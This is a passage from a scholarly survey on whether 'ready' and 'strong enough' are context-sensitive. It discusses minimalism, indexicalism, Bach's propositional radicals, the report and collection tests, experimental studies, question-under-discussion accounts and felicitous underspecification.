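Free enrichment now looks hard to limit. Recanati wants to be able to say what the tutor's utterance expresses, for example that Jill is ready for the exam. But that sentence expresses different things when the tutor and the invigilator use it, so he has to sharpen it, perhaps to "Jill knows enough French for the exam". This still leaves open whether she knows enough to pass or to get the top mark, and whether that is with or without the dictionary the rules allow. Borg and Fisher make the same point about Rowling's typewriter. "Old by the standards of the 1990s" can be sharpened further, because the standards of 1991 and 1999 were different. If a content is complete only when no further sharpening is possible, no sentence states a complete content, however long it is.

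Cappelen and Lepore used a similar regress to argue that moderate contextualists must end up accepting Travis's view. Borg agrees that the sharpening has no natural end. Contextualists can reply, as Borg and Fisher note, citing Agustín Rayo, that a content only has to rule possibilities in or out if they matter in the conversation. Jill's parents want to know whether she will pass. The possibilities they care about differ in how much French she knows, and the tutor's claim is true in some of these and false in the others. It doesn't also have to be clear whether the claim is true if Jill knows the whole syllabus but has lost her voice.

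This standard is sensible, but the thin proposition doesn't meet it. In the hallway, the live possibilities are that John has his coat on and that he doesn't. Borg's proposition, that he is ready for something, is true in both. Still, Borg and Fisher warn that the reply may be tricky to work out. One difficulty is that possibilities can become relevant after the speaker has finished. If the French exam turns out to have an oral part, the parents may wonder whether the tutor was right about a girl who has lost her voice. Then either he said something more definite than anyone realised, or what he said left the matter open.

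Travis can consistently accept the second answer. He doesn't think that a statement has to be true or false in every conceivable circumstance. The regress is a problem for those who claim they can write down a statement's content in a sentence that would mean the same on any occasion, and he never claimed that.

### Fisher on truth-evaluability

No one in the debate now requires a content to settle every possible case, including Borg, who makes exceptions for such things as vagueness and worlds with very different laws of nature. This leaves open how much a content must settle to count as true or false at all. Borg and Fisher mention Sarah Fisher's 2019 argument that it is a mistake to explain completeness in terms of truth-evaluability.

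Fisher starts from an undemanding standard, on which a content is truth-evaluable if it assigns a truth value to at least one possible situation. Even with no referent for "she", the meaning of "She is American" requires that there be at least one female American. The sentence is therefore false in any situation without one, which makes it truth-evaluable by this standard, although its meaning leaves its truth value open in other situations. Minimalists deny that it is truth-evaluable because they say context must first supply a referent. Radical contextualists also deny it, and they say that adding the referent isn't enough, since "American" might concern a tennis player's citizenship or her team. Both sides must be assuming a stricter standard, and Fisher can't find one that works.

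- Requiring a content to be true in at least one situation would exclude contradictions, which everyone regards as false.
- Requiring it to settle many or most situations raises the question of how many, and there may be infinitely many situations to begin with.
- Requiring it to settle them in the intuitively correct way brings in facts about what "she" means. One could appeal to those facts directly, without mentioning truth-evaluability.
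- Requiring it to settle the actual situation would exclude "She is American" but let in "She is demoniac", simply because there are no demons.

She therefore keeps the undemanding standard and calls the very weak content that meets it marginal content. She argues by elimination, and she admits that somebody may yet come up with a better standard.

The marginal content of "Jill is ready" gives only a necessary condition for the sentence's truth, namely that there is something Jill is ready for. In Borg's thin proposition, the same condition is both necessary and sufficient.

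| Situation | Marginal content | Borg's thin proposition | With the exam supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill is ready for nothing | false | false | false |
| Jill is ready for the party but not the exam | open | true | false |
| Jill is ready for the exam | open | true | true |

The marginal content never conflicts with what the speaker means, but it is less informative. (One could strengthen it slightly by counting the sentence as true if Jill is ready for absolutely everything, since it would then be true on any completion.) It also handles negation better than Borg's proposition does. If "not" swaps true and false and leaves open cases open, "Jill is not ready" is true when she is ready for nothing, and open otherwise. We therefore don't have to call the sentence false when a speaker uses it to say, correctly, that Jill is not ready for the exam.

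Fisher's argument helps minimalists against radical contextualists, who can no longer claim that a sentence has no truth-evaluable content apart from an occasion. Travis's own remark about the squash ball supports her. If "The ball is round" can't be true merely because the ball is on fire, its meaning alone excludes some situations. But her argument also means that minimalists can't defend their short list of context-sensitive words by saying that a sentence needs values for those words, and no others, to be true or false. "She is American" has a marginal content before anyone has picked out a woman, so the case for supplying a referent has to come from the meaning of "she".

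Contextualists still object that thin contents are useless to people who want to know what a speaker is telling them. Fisher thinks the dispute should be about this objection, and that radical contextualists should retreat to the moderate position, which can grant that thin contents exist but deny that they explain anything.

This argument is unlikely to persuade Bach. He could grant that the propositional radical in "Jill is ready" excludes a situation in which she is ready for nothing, and still insist that it isn't a proposition. The radical leaves most situations open because it lacks a constituent, which is different from describing them vaguely or cautiously. Someone who believes only that Jill is ready for something or other has a complete thought, but that thought is the proposition Borg assigns to the sentence, not Bach's radical.

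## Whether 'ready' and 'enough' pass the tests for context-sensitivity

Cappelen and Lepore distrust arguments that start from what Nina seems to say in the hallway, because what a speaker says depends on much besides the meaning of her sentence. According to *Liberating Content*, a review of their collected papers, they also accuse contextualists of having "down played or straight out overlooked" how easily people in different situations repeat and share one another's claims. Their tests for context-sensitivity are meant to exploit this. If a word contributes something different in each conversation, people elsewhere shouldn't be able to repeat a claim just by reusing the word.

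### Reports, collections and "too"

Leslie (2007), in *Moderately Sensitive Semantics*, sets out the tests with quotations from Cappelen and Lepore's book. In the report test, someone utters a sentence containing the disputed word. The tester then moves to a context that differs in whatever way contextualists think matters, and reports the utterance using "she said that" and the same word. The tester may adjust pronouns, tense and anything else that everyone agrees is context-sensitive. A context-sensitive word "typically blocks" such reports, so a true report is evidence that the word isn't context-sensitive.

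The word "I" blocks indirect reports that repeat another speaker's words. If Bill says "I am male", Mary can't report him by saying "Bill said that I am male". "Ready" doesn't seem to block such reports. Cappelen and Lepore, writing their book in a café, can report that Nina said that John is ready, whether she was talking about the exam or the rain. They can also say that in both conversations Nina said that John is ready. "Strong enough" seems to behave the same way. If an engineer discussing a cable says "Steel isn't strong enough", a secretary who knows nothing about cables can tell a caller that the engineer said that steel isn't strong enough.

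The collection test takes true utterances of a verb phrase about different subjects, made in different contexts, and checks whether a single use of the phrase can describe all the subjects. "Left yesterday" can fail this test. If "John left yesterday" and "Bill left yesterday" are truly said in different weeks, there may be no day on which "John and Bill left yesterday" is true. "Likes me" can fail too. Jill truly says "Ann likes me" and Bill truly says "Tom likes me", but it doesn't follow that anybody can truly say "Ann and Tom like me". Cappelen and Lepore find it perfectly natural, however, to move from true utterances of "John is ready" and "Bill is ready" to "Both John and Bill are ready". Similarly, if a builder says that steel is strong enough, meaning for a roof, and a tailor says that cotton is strong enough, meaning for a shirt button, someone who has heard only their words might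 conclude that steel and cotton are both strong enough.

John Hawthorne's reply to Cappelen and Lepore's book uses a closely related test based on ellipsis, which leaves out the second verb phrase and adds "too". "Ann likes me, and Tom does too" can't mean that Ann likes Jill and Tom likes Bill. "Jill is ready, and Bill is too" is much easier to accept from someone who doesn't know what either of them is ready for, and so is "Steel is strong enough, and cotton is too".

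Cappelen and Lepore conclude that "ready" makes the same contribution to every utterance. Even if they are right, this does not by itself show that there is a thin proposition that is true or false. Bach also holds that "ready" contributes the same thing everywhere, and MacFarlane's view, on which the proposition is constant but the standard shifts, also predicts shared reports. The conclusion counts against views on which the exam and the rain enter the content of Nina's two utterances, chiefly indexicalism and Recanati's view.

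### False utterances of "Jill is ready" even though Jill is ready

Cappelen and Lepore have another test, and Leslie thinks it the best of them. A word is context-sensitive only if some sentence S containing it makes this schema true:

There are (or can be) false utterances of "S" even though S.

"I" passes the test easily, because a woman can truly say that there are false utterances of "I am female" even though she is female, since men could utter the sentence. In a longer version of the test, the tester tells a story that supplies both contexts.

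Leslie tells such a story about "enough". She is hanging a light picture, so a small picture hook is strong enough. Yesterday a friend helping her hang a 25lb mirror said "Oh, a small picture hook is strong enough". That was false, and the mirror cracked. In her story about "ready", John is at a philosophers' convention, hopelessly unprepared for his job interviews, so he is not ready. An evangelist looking for lost souls spots him and says "Ah, he's ready!" The evangelist is right, and converts him.

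One might object that the picture-hook story works only because the phrase "given how light this picture is" brings the reader back to the first context. Leslie replies that a story about "then", which is on Cappelen and Lepore's own list, needs a similar cue.

She also informally polled people, most of them not philosophers of language, asking them to keep the time, the facts and the people named fixed. Nobody had trouble hearing the schema as true when S was "steel is strong enough" or a sentence with "ready". One or two people found "tall", "every" and even "then" less natural. Hardly anyone could accept the schema for "weighs 80kg", "is red" or "is tall for a pregnant giraffe that is standing up straight". Leslie doesn't say how many people she asked, and she says that a controlled experiment would outweigh her poll.

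If these judgements are right, the problem goes beyond whether one word belongs on a list of context-sensitive expressions. Cappelen and Lepore point out that a true instance of the schema refutes the matching truth schema. If there can be false utterances of "Jill is ready" even though Jill is ready, then it isn't the case that the sentence is true if and only if Jill is ready. The poll also suggests that treating "ready" as context-sensitive need not lead to treating every expression that way, since its results don't support doing so for the giraffe example.

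A minimalist can say that Leslie's respondents were judging what speakers assert with "ready", not its semantic content. But speakers also assert different things with "weighs 80kg" in conversations about diets and about elevators, so it would be puzzling that people hear the schema with "ready" as true and the one with "weighs 80kg" as false. Bach can more easily accept the result for "ready". On his view, a person can't use the clause "even though Jill is ready" to state anything until she has something in mind for Jill to be ready for, and the speakers of the false utterances had something else in mind.

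### "Left" and "nearby"

So "ready" looks context-sensitive by one test but not by the others. Hawthorne's examples suggest that the other tests are unreliable. If Ernie, in New York, says "A nearby restaurant has good Vietnamese food", Hawthorne, in Birmingham, can report that Ernie said that a nearby restaurant has good Vietnamese food. Or suppose the two men are facing each other, and Ernie says "The car went left" when a car goes to his left. Hawthorne can report that Ernie said that the car went left, although it went to Hawthorne's right. "Nearby" and "left" are plainly context-sensitive, yet Hawthorne can reuse both in his reports.

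The collection test gives a mixed result for "left". If Ernie and Hawthorne each turn to their own left, Hawthorne can say "We are both turning left", or "I turned left and Ernie did too". But if they are facing each other, and Ernie sees a ball roll to his left while Hawthorne sees a balloon drift to his, nobody can say that the ball and the balloon are moving left, or that the ball moved left and so did the balloon.

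Cappelen and Lepore answer in *Reply to Hawthorne* that the contexts in these examples don't differ in the relevant way. "Nearby" refers to a location salient in the context, which needn't be the speaker's own, and reporting Ernie's remark can make Ernie's location salient. The report is then no more surprising than Bill reporting his own remark with "I". They support this with a variation in which Hawthorne, looking for dinner in Birmingham, tells his friends that Ernie says that a nearby restaurant has good Vietnamese food. This report seems false because Birmingham is the salient location.

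This account of "nearby" is reasonable, but a contextualist can apparently say the same about "ready". One of Cappelen and Lepore's own examples makes the difficulty worse. A man answers a ringing payphone, and a woman says "There's a river nearby" and hangs up. They accept that he can report that she said there is a river nearby, though he has no idea where she is. Someone who reports that Nina said that John is ready, without knowing what for, seems to be in the same position.

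### How values shift inside reports and collections

Leslie turns this comparison into a theory. When "nearby" or "ready" occurs after "said that", three possible sources can supply the missing location or activity, in a fixed order of priority:

1. One that the reporter has linked to the original remark, for instance by mentioning what the conversation was about.
2. If there is none, one that is salient where the report takes place.
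3. If there is none of those either, whatever was salient to the original speaker, even if nobody present knows what it was.

She illustrates the theory with another John, who is about to be interviewed for his dream job and can barely remember what his thesis is about. The night before, when friends asked whether he could go to dinner, he said "Yes, I'm ready". The committee is willing to reschedule if his adviser agrees that he needs more time, but the adviser says "Hey, he said himself last night that he's ready". That report is false, because the interview is salient and the adviser hasn't mentioned dinner. If he had said "When we were talking about dinner last night, John said that he was ready", his report would have been true. Nina's own conversation determines whether the café report of her remark is true.

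Cappelen and Lepore reply to cases like the adviser's by saying that they need the report to be true in only some contexts. They think a salient interview directs people's attention to what speakers assert, and that to find the semantic content, one should look at reporters who neither know nor care what the original conversation was about.

Leslie's best example accepts that condition. Someone reports that Tom said that John was ready and that Barry, in a different context, said that he wasn't, and adds that the two of them didn't disagree. A reader who knows nothing about either conversation can accept all this. On Cappelen and Lepore's view, the semantic contents of the two remarks contradict each other, and ignorance is supposed to be the condition in which people attend to semantic content. On Leslie's view, each remark concerns whatever was salient to the man who made it. (She also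 doubts that reports made in complete ignorance are as natural as Cappelen and Lepore think, since many people would want to add "but I don't know what for".)

In her account of collections, Leslie distinguishes a reading based on the speaker's context from one based on the subject of the sentence. "John and Bill went to a nearby restaurant" can mean that each went to a restaurant near where he was, even if they live in different cities. "John is nearby" has no such reading, because it would mean that John is near himself. Her theory therefore correctly predicts that "John and Shanna are nearby" can't collect a remark made in San Francisco and another made in Princeton. It also explains the example of the ball and the balloon, since balloons, unlike people, don't have a left of their own.

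Lepore suggested to Leslie that "nearby" might be ambiguous, with a context-sensitive sense in "John is nearby" and an insensitive one in "a nearby restaurant". Leslie answers that "John is in a nearby restaurant", said in St Louis, doesn't combine with the same remark about James, said in Portland, even though "nearby" comes before the noun there too. This case differs because a person inside a restaurant isn't near it.

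Leslie proposes that "John and Bill are both ready" can likewise mean that each is ready for whatever is salient for him. The sentence needn't attribute the same property to both men, any more than "Every girl loves her mother" requires all the girls to love the same woman. So the collection test doesn't establish that "ready" has a constant meaning, though this doesn't show that its meaning shifts.

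### Surgery and lunch

Suppose Jill, a patient, is ready for surgery, and Bill, a visitor, is ready for lunch. Is "Jill and Bill are both ready" true?

A volunteer has taken two telephone messages, "Jill is ready" and "Bill is ready", without asking what either person is ready for. If she reports that Jill and Bill are both ready, her report sounds true. Cappelen and Lepore would expect this, and so would Borg, since Jill and Bill are each ready for something. But Leslie expects it too, because on her view each person's readiness can concern that person's own activity. Bach can say that the volunteer is relaying the words and leaving other people to complete them.

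Now a surgeon rings the ward to ask which patients to send down, and a porter replies, "Jill and Bill are both ready". This sounds false, and Bill could be sent to surgery when he isn't ready for it. An indexicalist says that surgery fills the slot, and Bach says that the porter means "ready for surgery". On Borg's account the porter's sentence is literally true, and Cappelen and Lepore must give it the same semantic content as the volunteer's. They explain the difference by what else the porter asserts.

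Finally, a nurse who knows all about Jill and Bill says to a colleague who also knows, "Jill and Bill are both ready". This sounds like a joke, but it shouldn't if being ready is something they share, as Cappelen and Lepore hold. If Jill is dancing a tango and Bill a foxtrot, it doesn't sound like a joke to say that both are dancing.

Leslie gives similar jokes. In one, her dinner guests are ready and the cook says that the beef tenderloin is ready, so she thinks that her guests and the tenderloin are both ready. She traces the clash to grammar. The guests are ready to eat and the tenderloin is ready for people to eat, and these have different underlying structures, like the two readings of "the goose is ready to eat". Since the clash persists when "to eat" is left out, she concludes that speakers represent the missing phrase anyway, and that there is no predicate "is ready, period". The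 sentence about Jill and Bill might clash for the same reason, since he is ready to eat and she is ready for someone to operate on her.

A minimalist could concede that "ready" has two senses, one for diners and one for meals, each with a constant content. But that wouldn't explain an example in a footnote of Leslie's, in which John is ready to run a marathon, Bill is ready to shoot a basket, and George is ready to fall down. "They are all ready" is still a sort of bad joke, although all three are ready to do something themselves. The example is evidence against Cappelen and Lepore, but it also raises a difficulty for Leslie. If "ready" can concern whatever is salient for each person, the sentence should mean that John, Bill and George are each ready for their own activity. She needs to explain why that reading is available to the ignorant volunteer and not to the well-informed nurse.

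### Reports have contexts too

Wieland (2010), in *Context Sensitivity and Indirect Reports*, objects to the report test itself. A report is also an utterance, made by a speaker with her own purposes, so there is no reason to assume that its content is minimal. In Wieland's main example, Anne says "The apple is red" once while sorting apples by skin colour, and again while cutting apples open to find a fungus that stains the flesh red. Cappelen and Lepore think that "Anne said that the apple is red" truly reports both remarks.

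Wieland argues that if the report means that Anne said the apple is red-skinned, it misreports her remark about the fungus, and if it means that she said the apple is red-fleshed, it misreports her other remark. A minimalist will answer that it means only that she said the apple is red, which she did both times. Wieland concludes that this argument is circular, because it assumes that every such utterance expresses a minimal proposition, which the test was supposed to provide evidence for. She imagines being hungry in a dark kitchen and asking Lepore whether an apple is red. He answers that Anne said that the apple is red, and Wieland bites into a mouthful of fungus. She thinks most reports are useful only if they convey the richer content of the original remark.

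In Nina's case, the objection is that "Nina said that John is ready" may be true of both her remarks because reporters and hearers let it be about whatever she had in mind. Wieland shows only that the true report doesn't establish a shared minimal content, not that there is none. When she says that the minimal report would be false of both of Anne's remarks, she assumes that Anne didn't also say the minimal thing, but Cappelen and Lepore hold that Anne did.

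Cappelen and Lepore had themselves argued against relying on reports. Their 1997 paper, *On an alleged connection between indirect speech and the theory of meaning*, rejects the common assumption that a sentence's semantic content is whatever a speaker says by uttering it. They can consistently make an exception for reports that use the same words and are made by people who know nothing of the context. But the examples of the volunteer, the payphone, and Tom and Barry all involve such reports, and "ready" and "nearby" behave alike in them.

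### Experiments on context-shifting

Experimenters have also asked ordinary speakers about the stories that contextualists tell. Hansen and Chemla's 2013 study covered the widest range of expressions. According to Ziółkowski's *Experimenting on Contextualism* (2017), each of the 39 participants judged ten scenarios and a control. Four scenarios involved "know", four involved colour words, one was about milk in a refrigerator and one was about a man's weight. Each scenario appeared in a context where contextualists expect people to accept the sentence and in one where they expect people to reject it. Each context was paired with both an affirmative and a negative sentence, for a total of 44 judgements per person. For most of the colour, milk and weight scenarios, people on average accepted the sentence in one context and rejected it in the other. For "know" the effect was very small. Grindrod,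 Andow and Hansen report in *Third-Person Knowledge Ascriptions* that experiments on "know" have mostly not supported the original case for contextualism about it.

In Hansen and Chemla's study, every participant saw both contexts. Ziółkowski argues that this may exaggerate the effect, because people who get the same question twice may infer that the experimenter wants two different answers. He retested the milk and weight scenarios on 128 people, comparing those who saw the accepting context first with those who saw the rejecting one first. In *The Context-Sensitivity of Color Adjectives and Folk Intuitions* (2021), he did the same for the colour scenarios with 732 people, and showed another 396 both contexts side by side. The table gives average ratings from people who had seen only one context, on a scale where 5 means full acceptance.

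| Sentence | Context favouring acceptance | Context favouring rejection |
|---|---|---|
| "There is milk in the refrigerator" (only a puddle) | cleaning the refrigerator: 4.33 | wanting milk for coffee: 4.00 |
| "I weigh 80 kilograms" (84 in winter clothes) | reporting on a diet: 4.50 | crossing a weak bridge: 3.42 |
| "There is gasoline in the garage" (only a puddle) | checking whether it is clean: 4.58 | a motorcyclist needs fuel: 2.41 |
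| "The leaves on my tree are green" (painted green) | decorating a stage set: 3.62 | studying leaf chemistry: 2.65 |

The difference for milk wasn't statistically significant, though it grew when people saw both contexts. In a scenario about apples, ratings were higher where contextualists predict rejection. Few individuals responded as contextualists predict, which the averages don't show. Among the 732 people who judged a colour sentence in both contexts, 61 per cent gave it the same rating twice, and only 14 per cent moved from accepting it to rejecting it. But the effect for painted leaves is fairly robust. Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz, in *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*, found it again with 431 participants, even when the speaker said only "These are green".

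Leslie's respondents refused to treat "weighs 80kg" as context-sensitive, yet truth ratings of "I weigh 80 kilograms" fell by more than a point between the diet and the bridge. So a sentence's truth ratings can shift between contexts even when its predicate yields no true instance of the "even though" schema. This fits Cappelen and Lepore's claim that judgements about single utterances are a poor guide to meaning, which Leslie also accepts.

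None of these experiments used "ready" or "enough", and there seems to be no published context-shifting experiment on either word. Leslie's informal poll comes closest. A study of Nina's two remarks would probably find a large shift, but every view in the debate predicts one, since each allows that people may be judging what Nina means. It would be more useful to ask people whether Tom and Barry disagreed, without telling them what either conversation was about.

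## What bare sentences entail and what settles the missing part

The word "ready" also has logical properties that people can check without imagining a particular context. Christopher Gauker builds a theory on two of them. "Tipper is ready" implies "Tipper is ready for something", but the reverse doesn't hold, because Tipper might only be ready for a nap.

If "Tipper is ready" means that Tipper is ready for something, as Borg holds, each sentence implies the other. Her account is therefore right that "ready" implies "ready for something" but wrong that "ready for something" implies "ready". She can reply that people who reject the second implication are thinking of what a speaker would mean by the bare sentence, not of its literal content. But the same problem turns up in other sentences. Siu (2020), in *Tipper is ready but he is not strong enough*, compares "ready" with "eat". It makes sense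 to say that Tipper's father cooked him a mushroom but Tipper ate without eating it, whereas it doesn't make sense to say that the exam is difficult but Tipper is ready without being ready for it. A speaker can also say without contradiction that every student with a difficult exam today isn't ready, but that they are all ready to party. If "ready" meant "ready for something", the speaker would be contradicting herself.

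Cappelen and Lepore have trouble explaining the other fact, that anyone who is ready is ready for something. They deny that the bare sentence means "ready for something", so they can allow that Tipper is ready for a nap without being ready, but they can't use that meaning to explain the inference from "ready" to "ready for something". People who have never wondered about the nature of readiness accept this inference at once. This suggests that they know it from knowing the word, which is a reason not to leave its explanation to the metaphysicians too. Rothschild and Segal's account doesn't explain the inference either, because nothing in it connects counting as ready by a conversation's standards with being ready for anything.

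For Bach, the bare sentence expresses only a propositional radical, which isn't true or false, so it can't imply anything in the usual, truth-preserving sense. He can still come close to Gauker's position by saying that every completion of the radical implies that Tipper is ready for something, and that this weak claim doesn't imply any particular completion. Fisher's marginal content also fits both claims, since it makes being ready for something necessary but not sufficient for the truth of the bare sentence.

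Indexicalists seem to do best. If the slot contains the exam, "Tipper is ready" entails that he is ready for something, but his being ready for something doesn't entail that he is ready for the exam. However, Schoubye and Stokke report in *What is Said?* that Gauker argues a silent pronoun gives wrong results for various other inferences. A simple case shows how trouble can arise. Someone who points at two dishes can consistently say "Tipper likes that, and he doesn't like that". If "ready" is followed by a silent "that", then "Tipper is ready, and he isn't ready" should sound just as consistent, with the exam in one slot and the rain in the other, but it sounds like a contradiction. An indexicalist can reply that silent items don't change their values so freely within a sentence, though this makes them less like pronouns.

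### Gauker's semantics

In Gauker's theory, a context contains a set of basic propositions and negations of basic propositions, such as that Tipper is ready for the exam or that Tipper is not ready for the rain. The contents of this set determine whether "Tipper is ready" is true in the context. As Schoubye and Stokke summarise the condition, the sentence is true if and only if

- there is a relevant event that Tipper is ready for, and
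- there is no relevant event that Tipper is not ready for.

Suppose only two events could matter, an exam and a rainstorm. The table shows three small contexts, on the assumption that "Tipper is ready for something" requires only that he is ready for at least one relevant event.

| Propositions in the context | "Tipper is ready" | "Tipper is ready for something" |
|---|---|---|
| Tipper is ready for the exam | true | true |
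| Tipper is not ready for the rain | not true | not true |
| Tipper is ready for the exam; Tipper is not ready for the rain | not true | true |

The bottom row shows why "ready for something" doesn't imply "ready". "Ready" does imply "ready for something" in every context, because "Tipper is ready" is true only if he is ready for a relevant event. The theory also avoids Borg's worry that "Jill is ready" and "Jill is not ready" might both be true when Jill is ready for the party but not for the exam, because she isn't ready if both events are relevant.

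In effect, Tipper has to be ready for everything relevant. This causes a problem in the timetable clash described earlier, where Jill had prepared for French but not for law, and only one of the two exams began before she was ready. If both exams are in the context, she wasn't ready at nine, so both began before she was ready. Gauker could let the phrase "only one exam" change the context for each exam, so that only French is relevant when the phrase is applied to French. The changing context would then serve the same function as the indexicalist's variable.

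Gauker also holds that what belongs in the context depends on what is objectively relevant to the conversation, not on what the speakers have in mind. Suppose the street outside the apartment has flooded and nobody in the hallway knows. If the flood is relevant, "John is ready" may be false even though John has put on his coat and shoes, and nobody present could say what made it false. Recanati thinks speakers are aware of what they say, so he would find this hard to accept.

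### The question under discussion

Schoubye and Stokke find the missing part in the question under discussion, the question that speakers are trying to answer at a given moment in a conversation. They take this notion from the linguist Craige Roberts and credit Mandy Simons with the idea of applying it to Bach's examples. Nobody needs to have asked the question aloud, because hearers can often infer it, for instance from which word a speaker stresses.

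In their theory, words and grammar give each sentence a weak content. For "Tipper is ready", this is Borg's thin proposition that Tipper is ready for at least one thing. But they don't think the weak content determines whether an utterance is true or false. A question divides the possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer, and a proposition is relevant to the question if it consists of some but not all of these cells. What a speaker says is the weakest relevant proposition that entails the weak content, meaning the one that rules out the least.

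Suppose someone asks "Is Tipper ready for the exam?" and gets the reply "Tipper is ready". The question creates two cells.

1. In every world in the "yes" cell, Tipper is ready for the exam. He is therefore ready for at least one thing, so this answer entails the weak content.
2. The "no" cell includes worlds in which Tipper is ready for nothing at all, so this answer doesn't entail the weak content.
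3. Only "yes" is left, so the reply says that Tipper is ready for the exam.

The steel example shows why the rule requires the weakest proposition. Mike explains that a space shuttle has to carry 35 tons of cargo and survive extreme temperatures and violent dust storms, and he asks which material is strong enough. Carl replies, "Steel is strong enough." If steel, aluminium and iron are the only candidates, each either is or isn't strong enough for the shuttle, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. Steel is strong enough in four of them. An answer that includes any of the other four doesn't entail the weak content, because it leaves open that steel isn't strong enough for anything. The weakest remaining answer combines all four steel cells and is the proposition that steel is strong enough for the shuttle. A stronger answer would add something about aluminium or iron, which Carl didn't mention.

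The rule has to change for negated sentences. Suppose an engineer is asked whether steel is strong enough for the cable and says, "Steel isn't strong enough." The weak content of her sentence is that steel isn't strong enough for anything. Neither "yes" nor "no" entails this content, but the content entails "no". Schoubye and Stokke therefore revise the rule so that what a speaker says must either entail the weak content or follow from it. The engineer then says only that steel isn't strong enough for the cable, which is true. This improves on Borg's account, on which her sentence is literally false.

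The theory also offers a way to stop Cappelen and Lepore's endless questions about roofs and temperatures. Carl's remark settles whether steel can withstand the dust storms, because Mike's question mentioned them, but not how much steel the shuttle needs, because nobody asked about that.

If every sentence has a weak content, we need to explain why "Tipper is ready" feels incomplete when "Smith weighs 80kg" doesn't. Schoubye and Stokke answer that it is almost never useful to learn that someone is ready for something or other, but it is often useful to know roughly what Smith weighs. They predict that in a sufficiently bizarre conversation about who is ready for at least one thing, the bare sentence could express just its weak content. The example of the bell that rings whenever Jill becomes ready for anything comes close to such a conversation, yet "Jill is ready!" still sounds wrong there.

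### Too much and too little

The rule depends only on the weak content and the question, so two sentences with the same weak content must convey the same thing in answer to the same question. "Tipper is ready" and "Tipper is ready for something" have the same weak content. The rule therefore implies that someone who asks whether Tipper is ready for the exam should take "He is ready for something" as a plain "yes", which nobody would do.

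Schoubye and Stokke discuss a similar case, in which someone asks whether Mary is awake and gets the reply "Someone is awake". The rule seems to turn this reply into the claim that Mary is awake. They answer that the speaker has to stress "someone", and that this shows she is addressing a different question, namely who is awake. They could presumably say the same about a stressed "something".

Siu gives an example that stress can't explain. Anne asks, "Is Tipper a robot?" and Bob replies, "Tipper has some robot parts in him." Bob may not know whether Tipper is a robot and may only be offering relevant information. But if Tipper is a robot, he has robot parts, so the answer "yes" entails the weak content of Bob's sentence. The answer "no" neither entails it nor follows from it. By the rule, then, Bob is saying that Tipper is a robot. The result is even worse when Anne asks whether every student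 likes Tipper and Bob replies that a student likes him. Bob suggests that not every student does, but by the rule he is saying that every student does.

One could reply that Bob is addressing an unspoken question about which facts bear on whether Tipper is a robot. Siu finds this reply plausible but thinks it creates a problem. If hearers may switch to an unspoken question whenever a speaker avoids a simple "yes", they might also do so when someone asks whether Tipper is ready for the party and the speaker answers "Tipper is ready" instead of "yes".

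The rule also predicts too little. Asked whether Tipper is ready and strong enough to kill a dragon, someone answers, "Tipper is ready but he is not strong enough." The weak content of this answer is that Tipper is ready for something and not strong enough for anything, whereas the speaker says that Tipper is ready to kill a dragon but not strong enough to kill one. Being ready for something doesn't imply being ready to kill a dragon, and being too weak to kill a dragon doesn't imply being too weak for everything. Neither proposition entails the other, so the rule doesn't predict what the speaker obviously says.

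Perhaps the sentence answers two questions, one with each half. Siu has another example that can't be divided this way. Asked whether everyone who is ready to kill a dragon is strong enough to do so, a speaker answers, "Whoever is ready is strong enough." The weak content of this answer is that everyone who is ready for something is strong enough for something. Again, neither the weak content nor the speaker's claim entails the other. Someone who is ready to kill a dragon might be strong enough only to lift a teaspoon, so the weak content could be true while the speaker's claim is false. And someone who is ready for a nap might not be strong enough for anything, which would make the weak content false without affecting the claim about dragons.

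These examples suggest that a theory has to complete "ready" and "strong enough" where they occur, before the rest of the sentence operates on them. Bach's view led to the same conclusion about conditionals. Siu proposes that in the dragon conversation "is ready" contributes the property of being ready to kill a dragon, and that the question under discussion only helps hearers work this out. That is a sensible role for the question, but something else must then determine the completion.

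### When nothing settles the completion

Jeffrey King argues that sometimes nothing settles the missing part, and that conversations proceed perfectly well anyway. He calls this felicitous underspecification. In *Précis of felicitous underspecification*, King (2024) describes surfing with a friend at Lost Winds beach. A loosely defined group of surfers to the south kept getting incredible rides, and King said, "Those guys are good." He had no exact group in mind, and nothing else in the situation picked one out from several overlapping groups that were equally good candidates. His friend found nothing wrong with the remark.

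Failing to settle on a value sometimes leaves hearers at a loss, as when someone says "He is smart" out of the blue, with no man in view or in mind. King holds that every word whose meaning doesn't by itself provide a value in context can also be used harmlessly without settling on one, and his list of such words includes "ready" in "Molly is ready".

Jill is going away for the weekend, and a driver has come to take her to the station. Her flatmate calls down, "Jill is ready!" This could mean that Jill is ready to leave the flat, ready for the train journey, or ready for the weekend. If she is at the door with her ticket but has forgotten her swimming things, she is ready to leave and ready for the journey, but not for the weekend. The flatmate needn't have had a particular meaning in mind, and the driver doesn't have to choose one.

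Jeffrey King proposes a rule for how an underspecified remark changes what the participants in a conversation jointly accept. In the 3:16 interview *Jeffrey King and Felicitous Underspecifications*, he gives the example of Cindy, who got to a job interview by borrowing Perez's car. Perez owns one car and leases another, and nobody cares which one Cindy borrowed. The candidates are that she borrowed the car he owns and that she borrowed the car he leases. Their disjunction is that she borrowed one or the other, and their conjunction is that she borrowed both. Roughly, hearers should accept the disjunction if it helps to answer the question under discussion, unless the conjunction answers it better and doesn't conflict with what everyone already accepts. Here the question is how Cindy got there, so the disjunction is enough.

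If Jill can set off when she is ready in any one of the three ways, the driver should accept only that she is ready in at least one of them. If she can't set off unless she is ready in all three, he should accept that she is ready in all three. King told 3:16 that he is now inclined to think the speaker also asserts what the driver should accept.

Roberts (2024), in *Anaphora resolution vs. supplementation*, doubts that most of King's examples are unsettled. She thinks words like "ready" pick up something already under discussion, much as pronouns do, and that what they pick up can itself be indefinite. Suppose one of four neighbourhood raccoons got into the garbage. A speaker can add "It made a mess" without knowing which raccoon it was, and the pronoun still has only one thing to pick up, the raccoon that got into the garbage. Similarly, the flatmate's "ready" might pick up the trip, even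 if nobody has decided what being ready for the trip includes. Roberts concedes that some cases are unsettled, such as "I broke my arm skiing", which doesn't imply that the speaker has only one arm.

This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If being ready for the trip might or might not include having swimming things, there are still at least two claims the flatmate could be making.

### Understanding without one proposition

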